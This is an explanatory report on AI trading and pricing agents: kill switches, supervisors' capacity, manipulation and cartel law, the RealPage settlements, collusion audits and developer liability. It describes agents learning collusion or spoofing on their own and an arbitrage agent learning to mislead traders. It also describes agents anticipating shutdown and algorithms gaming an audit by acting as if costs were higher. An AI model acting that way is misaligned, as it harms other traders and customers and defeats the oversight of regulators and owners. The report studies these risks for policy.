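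*AI and financial stability* (2025), a presentation to bank supervisors by Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives reasons to doubt that an off switch would be enough. If AI systems run a bank's payments or manage its cash, switching them off could do more damage than the fault. Several firms' systems may be reacting to one another, so stopping one may not stop the process. Danielsson also warns that AI systems may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

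A trading agent that expects to be shut down has the same reason to sell early as an investor who expects a circuit breaker, even if the agent doesn't resist its owner. Keeping the trigger secret would make a shutdown harder to anticipate, but it would also leave honest firms unsure when they might lose the ability to trade.

### The case that present rules are enough

Knight and Citigroup both broke existing rules. US regulators fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in the first case under the market access rule, and UK regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024. Better enforcement of those rules, rather than a new law on AI, might have prevented both accidents.

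The existing rules are also broad enough to cover AI. The EU's definition of algorithmic trading includes any program that decides when to trade, how much or at what price, whether it is a language model or a simple script. ESMA's briefing explains how firms and national supervisors should apply the current rules to AI, and adds no new obligations. New rules written for today's language models might quickly become outdated, and firms would then have two overlapping sets of rules to follow.

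Enforcement seems to have plenty of room for improvement. ESMA's 2024 review found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices differed and were not always robust.

This is a good argument about faults inside one firm. It is much weaker when the market falls because firms' programs react alike, since enforcement can't help if no firm has broken a rule. The circuit breaker would halt trading, but only after prices had fallen far enough to trigger it. The AFM asks whether supervisors need further powers to act when interacting models disrupt the market, but it doesn't say what those powers should be.

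### Can the authorities keep up?

Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, an economist at the Bank of Canada, have written the most detailed case that supervisors are falling behind. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they used a game-theoretic model to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe. In a crisis, an investor does better by staying invested if the shock passes, but if everyone else is going to sell, it is best to sell first. AI systems can recognize the signs and act on them sooner, and each one's sales give the others more reason to sell.

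An article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) suggests that financial crises which once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. Committees that meet to approve emergency lending would then act too late. This conclusion is based on theory, not on observations of AI systems in a crisis, and much depends on how much money such systems will be allowed to move without approval.

Supervisors also have to watch every loophole, while someone trying to evade the rules needs only one (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*). If a market has 100 weak points and a supervisor has a 99% chance of covering each, the chance of covering them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

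AI is likely to help supervisors most with routine work such as detecting fraud, where there are many past cases and the rules change slowly. It will probably help least with financial crises, because a typical rich country has one only every 43 years and each differs from the last.

Surveillance is a routine task that regulators can partly automate. In August 2025 the CFTC, the US futures regulator, said it would replace its 1990s surveillance system with Nasdaq software that raises automatic alerts and compares activity across markets. Software can search far more records than people can, but staff still have to judge the results. If one trading pattern in 50,000 is abusive, a program that catches 95% of abusive patterns and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones will produce about 50 false alarms for every real case.

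Danielsson and Uthemann propose several ways to help supervisors act faster. Authorities could connect their own AI systems directly to those of banks and ask how the banks' systems would respond to a shock. They could train a shared model without exchanging confidential data, by each training it on their own data and combining only the resulting weights. They could also set up emergency lending or purchases that start automatically.

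An automatic purchase could prevent some attacks as well as end them. Suppose a bond trades at 97, and a group of agents could profit by selling it until panic drives the price to 80, then buying it back. If the central bank has promised to buy at 90, the price can't fall much below that, and the possible gain drops from 17 to about 7. But investors may borrow more to buy the bond because they know their loss is limited. Danielsson accepts that a badly designed trigger would invite this kind of gaming.

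Cost is another obstacle. Danielsson and Uthemann put the price of a leading private AI system at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and doubt that most authorities could build one. They may not need to, because an authority could run a fairly capable open model on its own computers. Breeden notes that open models may lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months. The authority would still need people who understand both the model and the market, and trading firms can usually pay them more.

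Central banks are building artificial markets to see how AI traders behave. The Bank of England has told parliament that its tests will focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a simulated market for comparing language models' portfolio decisions with those of rule-based managers under the same conditions. The BIS also aims to find out which features of the agents make them act alike and which interventions change that. The project was still under way when the BIS last described it, and no results had been reported.

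Simulations like this are probably the best way to try out a market-wide kill switch, because nobody can safely test one on a real market. Researchers could run the same simulated crash with no switch, with a switch that stops everyone and with a switch that stops one model, to see whether agents that know about the switch sell sooner. The results would hold only for the models and instructions tested. Firms will change both and will adapt to whatever rule the authorities set, so supervisors would have to keep repeating the tests with the systems firms are using.

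## Laws on manipulation and collusion when no person intended the result

An exchange can halt a faulty trading program without proving wrongdoing, but a court usually needs that proof before it can punish the program's owner. Legislators wrote the laws on manipulation and price-fixing with people in mind, so prosecutors look for evidence of a trader's intent or an agreement between firms. A learning agent can cause the same harm without anyone planning or discussing it. European manipulation law can cover some of these cases because an order's effect can be enough to break the law, but cartel law in the US and the EU mostly can't.

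### What a US prosecutor has to prove

US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent. The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures, bans bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Honest traders cancel many of their orders too, so a prosecutor has to show that the trader already meant to cancel when placing the order.

In 2015, a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial for spoofing. His software placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. As evidence of intent, the programmer who wrote it testified that the large orders were meant to act as a decoy. Trading records supported this: about 36% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange led to trades, but only 0.08% of the large ones did. A reinforcement learner that discovered the same strategy would leave similar trading records,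 but no programmer could testify that anyone had asked for a decoy.

To prove the wider offence of manipulating a futures price, the authorities have traditionally had to show that the trader could influence the price, that the price became artificial, and that the trader caused this and intended it. Since 2011 the CFTC has also been able to bring civil cases over reckless deception, where a trader ignored an obvious danger of misleading the market. The federal rule on electricity markets, which regulators applied to JPMorgan's bidding, also requires intent or recklessness.

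A company has no mind of its own, so courts normally attribute its employees' intentions to it. If a program chose the strategy, there may be no intention to attribute, because a program isn't a legal person and can't be an "agent" under the usual US principles of agency law.

Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem in 2020. Three years earlier, a fault on the crypto exchange Quoine had let a trading firm's program sell one currency for another at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the dispute was partly about whether the firm had known that the other side was making a mistake. The court ruled that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, mainly at the time of writing the program. This approach suits a program with fixed rules, because everything it does follows from what somebody wrote, but it is much less help with a program that learns,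 because the programmer may have chosen only the goal.

Rules based on intent also give firms a reason not to monitor their agents closely. If a firm's monitoring reveals that its agent spoofs, the firm has to stop it or risk looking reckless. A firm without monitoring can keep the profits and truthfully say that it didn't know. US courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed that wrongdoing was highly probable and took active steps to avoid confirming it. A firm that simply never tested its agent for spoofing may not meet that standard.

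### When the effect of an order is enough

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, bans orders and trades that give or are likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or that hold or are likely to hold a price at an abnormal or artificial level. This part of the definition of manipulation doesn't mention intent, and the regulation expressly covers algorithmic strategies. A trader has a defence if it can show that it had a legitimate reason for the order and that the order fits a market practice the supervisor accepts.

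In the earlier spoofing example, orders that the spoofer hoped would never trade raised the buyers' share of the order book from 50% to 86%. A European supervisor could call that a misleading signal whether a person or a learning agent placed the orders. The maximum fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover. Intent still matters for criminal punishment, because the EU requirement that member states make manipulation a crime covers only serious and intentional cases.

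An effect can also be hard to prove. In the example where speculators pushed a share to $110, the reader is told that the share was worth $104. A real supervisor would have to estimate that value, and the speculators could answer that they bought on good information and sold when the price looked too high. Spoofing at least leaves a record of the cancelled orders.

### Why cartel law needs an agreement

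Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US cartel law, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two firms that watch each other and both keep their prices high have not necessarily formed any of these. In 1993, the Supreme Court described this behavior, called tacit collusion, as "not in itself unlawful".

EU law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so rivals can break it by exchanging their pricing plans without promising anything. Each firm may still adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. In 1993 the EU's highest court threw out most of a case against wood pulp producers because their similar prices had plausible explanations other than collusion.

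A practical reason for requiring an agreement is that a court can order competitors to stop meeting but can't sensibly order them to ignore each other's prices. Two petrol stations on the same road, for example, can read each other's signs, and each may decide not to cut its price because the other would follow within the hour. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor, made this argument in 1962. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that firms choose to collude tacitly and that the law could punish them for it. US courts have mostly sided with Turner.

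The Federal Trade Commission tried using a separate law against unfair methods of competition, which doesn't require an agreement. It challenged practices that four makers of a petrol additive had each adopted, such as giving long notice of price rises. An appeals court rejected the case in 1984, partly because the commission had shown neither collusion nor an anticompetitive purpose.

### Two agents that hold back

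The collusion experiments provide a test case in which two firms' agents each learn to order 53 shares instead of the 71 they would have ordered under competition. The firms have never been in contact, told their agents only to make a profit, and don't know what the agents have learned. The price rises by 50 cents on the agents' information instead of 67, so the price is less accurate, and both firms earn more. The last column of the table gives the likely result for a different pair of agents, which learn to inflate a price and sell to trend followers.

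| Law | What the authorities must show | Agents that hold back | Agents that inflate a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manipulation law | Intent, or recklessness in some civil cases | Lawful | Lawful unless a firm meant it or was reckless |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | A misleading signal or an artificial price can be enough | Probably lawful | Probably a breach |
| US and EU cartel law | An agreement or, in the EU, a concerted practice | Lawful | Lawful |

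The agents that hold back probably comply even with the European rule on effects, because each order for 53 shares is genuine and nobody has a duty to trade on everything they know. A supervisor could argue that the agents kept the price at an artificial level, but it would then have to explain why the price should have risen by 67 cents instead of 50.

If a firm learns that its agent is inflating prices and leaves it running, US authorities can show the knowledge they would otherwise lack in a manipulation case. But under cartel law, a firm that learns its agent is holding back from competing can generally leave it running, because profiting from a rival's restraint is not an agreement. The firm would break that law if it and its rival promised each other not to retrain their agents.

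### Should the law change?

The example follows experiments by Goldstein, Dou and Ji. Goldstein thinks regulators may need to change their approach to collusion. He says they have looked for communication or intent because people find it hard to sustain collusion without them. In simulation, learning agents sustained it with neither. "They're not sending emails, they're not meeting with each other," he says in Butler's *Trading bots are evolving*. The absence of messages is therefore no longer good evidence that traders are competing.

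Algorithms also weaken Turner's objection. A court can have experts run a firm's software against simulated rivals, whereas it can't inspect a manager's private reasons for not cutting a price. It can also order the firm to change the software's goal or training. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as rewarding rivals for high prices and punishing them for low ones. Firms would then know what to avoid. But a ban on punishment would miss many of the agents in later experiments, which kept prices high without punishing anybody.

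Filippo Annunziata, a professor of financial law at Bocconi University, by contrast, told Butler that the EU's trading rules "shouldn't be revised" and that supervisors need better tools for detecting manipulation. He also suggested requiring developers to build circuit breakers into trading agents to stop them before they manipulated anything. This would work only if the software could recognise manipulation in advance, which is hard when the same purchase can be honest or manipulative depending on what follows.

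Azzutti (2024) criticises the EU rules in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*. He separates cases in which people deliberately misuse an AI system from cases in which the system learns misconduct by itself. The ordinary legal tests of causation, foreseeability and intent are hard to apply to the second kind. He also finds the prohibitions unclear and the liability rules too fragmented between countries. His proposals include a definition of manipulation centred on harm, stronger liability rules and EU-wide surveillance. He would also drop the principle that the law should treat all trading technology alike, and set stricter requirements for riskier AI systems.

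Michael Wellman and the finance scholar Uday Rajan argued in 2017 that more competent trading agents would take more initiative, so the law would need clearer boundaries for them. Wellman told the Future of Life Institute that an agent instructed to profit from price gaps between markets, a practice called arbitrage, might also learn to create such gaps by misleading other traders. Its owner, who asked only for arbitrage, may not notice that some of the profits came from deception.

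Annunziata and Goldstein disagree less than it seems. Annunziata was discussing manipulation, which the EU already has an effects-based rule against, so better detection could help a lot. Goldstein's strongest case is collusion, where even perfect detection wouldn't help because the conduct is legal. The main reason for caution about a new law is that the evidence comes from simulations. A law against parallel behaviour could also cover many firms that set similar prices only because they have similar costs.

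Any rules that legislators write for AI agents will need to be enforced. *Institutional AI* tested enforcement with pairs of firms that were run by language models and could divide up a market, in 90 runs of each version. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules, and adding a written ban to the firms' instructions made no reliable difference. In a third version, a program checked the public market results against published rules and imposed penalties when the results showed signs of coordination. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The program didn't need to establish what any firm intended, but its task was easier than a real regulator's because the researchers had designed the market and knew which signs to look for.

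### RealPage and shared pricing software

The best-known cases on pricing algorithms concern software that many competitors share. Cartel law is easier to apply to shared software than to independent agents, because each competitor has a contract with the same supplier and may be sending it confidential data.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued the company in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used landlords' private records, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to recommend rents to their competitors. It also had "guardrails" that overrode the model's ordinary results in ways that tended to push rents up.

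The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage and its customers had made two kinds of unlawful agreement, one to share sensitive information and one to use software that they all knew would align prices. It did not have to show that a model had learned to collude, because people had signed the contracts. RealPage and its customers had also used the phrase "a rising tide" to describe how the software would move rents together.

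The settlement that RealPage accepted in November 2025 treats running the software and training it differently:

| Activity | Main restriction |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No private data from competing properties, with narrow exceptions |
| Training a model | Private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a current lease |
| Estimating local effects | Existing models can't use areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on private data can't use areas smaller than the country |
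| Limiting price changes | Limits on rises and falls must be symmetrical, and each landlord must choose its own |
| Accepting recommendations | RealPage can't stop a landlord from rejecting one |

A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months. Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* quotes a critic who said the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy", which is an exaggeration given how much private data the software loses. But competing landlords can still use the same models, and year-old data can still reveal a lot about how tenants respond to higher rents. The landlords' prices may therefore stay more alike than if each had its own software.

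Enforcement continued through 2026. In March, the court approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). In June, it approved a $7 million settlement between nine states and another landlord, LivCor (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). The District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

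Some of the terms for a third landlord, Willow Bridge, are stricter. Under the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, Willow Bridge generally can't use outside software trained on other owners' private data, however old. It also can't agree with another owner, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular product. But it may use any product that meets the terms of the RealPage settlement, so its terms are less different in practice than they first appear. The filing treated the RealPage judgment as not yet entered by the court.

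Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). States that sued alongside the federal government have argued that the federal deal with RealPage doesn't resolve their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Because the main defendants have settled, these cases have produced much less guidance on what is illegal than a trial would have.

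In August 2025, an appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels' licences for the same pricing software did not, on their own, unlawfully restrain competition. By the time of the appeal, the guests who had sued the hotels no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another, and they did not allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

### The new laws in California and New York

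California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was probably illegal already. It also bans coercing anyone into adopting the recommended price. Lawsuits are easier to start under the law because a complaint no longer needs to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million.

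New York's law of October 2025 is stricter but applies only to rented homes. It bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses several landlords' data. In effect, it treats using the software as the unlawful agreement. Another New York law from 2025 requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. That can help a customer who is singled out for a higher price, but it doesn't stop sellers from keeping prices high for everyone.

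Neither state's rules on shared software would cover the two trading agents, even if they applied to share trading, because each firm has its own program. The rules are harder to apply to shops that rent the same language model. If two shops in California ask one model to recommend prices and it looks up competitors' prices online, they may well be using a common pricing algorithm. Even then, they would break the law only if they had also conspired or coerced someone. If each shop chose the model separately, customers could pay the high prices seen in the experiments without anyone being liable.

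### Auditing an algorithm's data

In 2024 the computer scientists Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed a test for collusion that ignores intentions and agreements. An auditor uses a seller's pricing records to calculate how much more the seller could have earned with different prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. The missed profit should be small for a competitive seller and large for a colluding one, because collusion means passing up the immediate gain from undercutting rivals.

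Take a seller that charged $10 and sold 20 units a day. The auditor estimates that it would have sold 40 units a day at $8:

| Price | Daily sales | Daily profit if each unit costs $4 | Daily profit if each unit costs $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20 | $120 | $80 |
| $8 | 40 | $160 | $80 |

With a unit cost of $4, the seller missed $40 a day in profit by not charging $8. The auditor repeats this calculation for each price the seller used, picking the best alternative each time, and then averages the missed profit over the whole period. The seller passes if this average, which economists call "calibrated regret", is close to zero.

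A weaker test, without the separate calculations, would compare the seller's total profit with what one fixed price would have earned over the whole period. Hartline and colleagues showed in a 2025 follow-up that a rival can steer an algorithm that passes only this test into charging high prices.

Estimating the 40 sales requires data on other prices, so the software must sometimes try them at random and record the odds of choosing each one. If it charges $8 on a random 5% of days, 1,000 days of records will include about 50 days of sales at that price. The original proposal required software to give every possible price some chance. The follow-up relaxed this requirement by assuming the worst about anything the data leave uncertain.

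Passing shows that the seller's prices were close to the most profitable response to its rivals' prices, assuming a plausible cost. In standard models, if all the sellers pass and the costs used are accurate, prices end up near the competitive level. Passing doesn't prove that the sellers never communicated, and it isn't a defence if they did.

The table also shows how the audit can mislead. At a cost of $6, the prices of $10 and $8 are equally profitable, so the audit finds no missed profit. The auditor usually doesn't know the true cost, and the original test uses whichever plausible cost makes the seller look best. A seller whose true cost is $4 will therefore pass if the auditor considers $6 plausible. The follow-up acknowledges that an algorithm can pass by behaving as if its costs were higher, and suggests considering only costs that are reasonable for the industry.

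Innocent sellers can also fail the audit. Poor software may miss profitable prices without colluding, and a new shop may deliberately charge too little for a year to attract customers. A failed audit is therefore better used as a reason to investigate or order a software change than as proof of a cartel.

The same idea could apply to trading, although it was designed for sellers. In the earlier table of speculators' orders, two agents that each order 53 shares earn $26.60 each, but either would have earned $30.00 by ordering 80 while the other still ordered 53. Each would fail the audit by $3.40 a round. The auditor wouldn't need to know whether an agent held back to avoid retaliation or because of a flaw in its learning. But the auditor would have to estimate how far the larger order would have moved the price, and in a real market an error in that estimate could easily change the estimated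 profit by more than $3.40.

### Who answers for an agent?

An audit can identify a harmful agent, but it can't settle who should pay for the harm. If a professional firm trades with its own program, the firm should usually pay. Responsibility is harder to assign when a small investor uses an agent, because one company may have developed the model, another may run the brokerage, and the customer may have given only a vague instruction such as "make me money".

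On 28 October 2026, the CFTC held a public forum on AI and agentic finance, the first in a series on new financial technology. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach that also takes account of the risks, and asked the industry for advice, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. His questions covered registration, liability and "know your agent" checks.

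US law generally requires people who are paid to advise others on futures to register with the CFTC. An LLM agent that recommends futures trades does similar work, but it can't register or take responsibility for its advice. The duty could fall on the company that developed the model, the company that adapted it for trading, or the broker that offers it. A developer could fairly object to registering as an adviser just because its general-purpose model can discuss wheat futures.

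"Know your agent" adapts the rule that banks must check who their customers are. A broker might have to record who owns an agent, what it has permission to do and which model it runs on. If one agent's model turned out to be faulty, supervisors with access to the records could find the other agents that use it, which they can't reliably do now. But identifying the owner wouldn't show that the owner intended what the agent did, so a US spoofing case could still fail.

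Developers are rarely held criminally liable when customers use their software to manipulate markets. In 2018 US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built custom trading software for Navinder Sarao, with helping him to spoof. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy in 2019, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. A company that sells a general model to millions of people knows far less about how each customer will use it than a company that builds a custom tool for one customer.

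The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The case for this is that a developer can correct a fault in every copy of a model at once, while each customer sees only one agent. But the developer can't see every customer's instructions, and in the pricing experiments a few words in those instructions could determine whether agents colluded. A developer that had to pay for all the resulting harm might bar its models from trading.

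Developer liability would probably work best when an agent causes one large, visible loss. It would be much harder to apply to the two agents that hold back. Their restraint makes a price 17 cents less accurate and spreads small losses over many traders, none of whom is likely to notice. Any who did would have to persuade a court that the developer owes damages for conduct that is lawful for the firms that profited from it.
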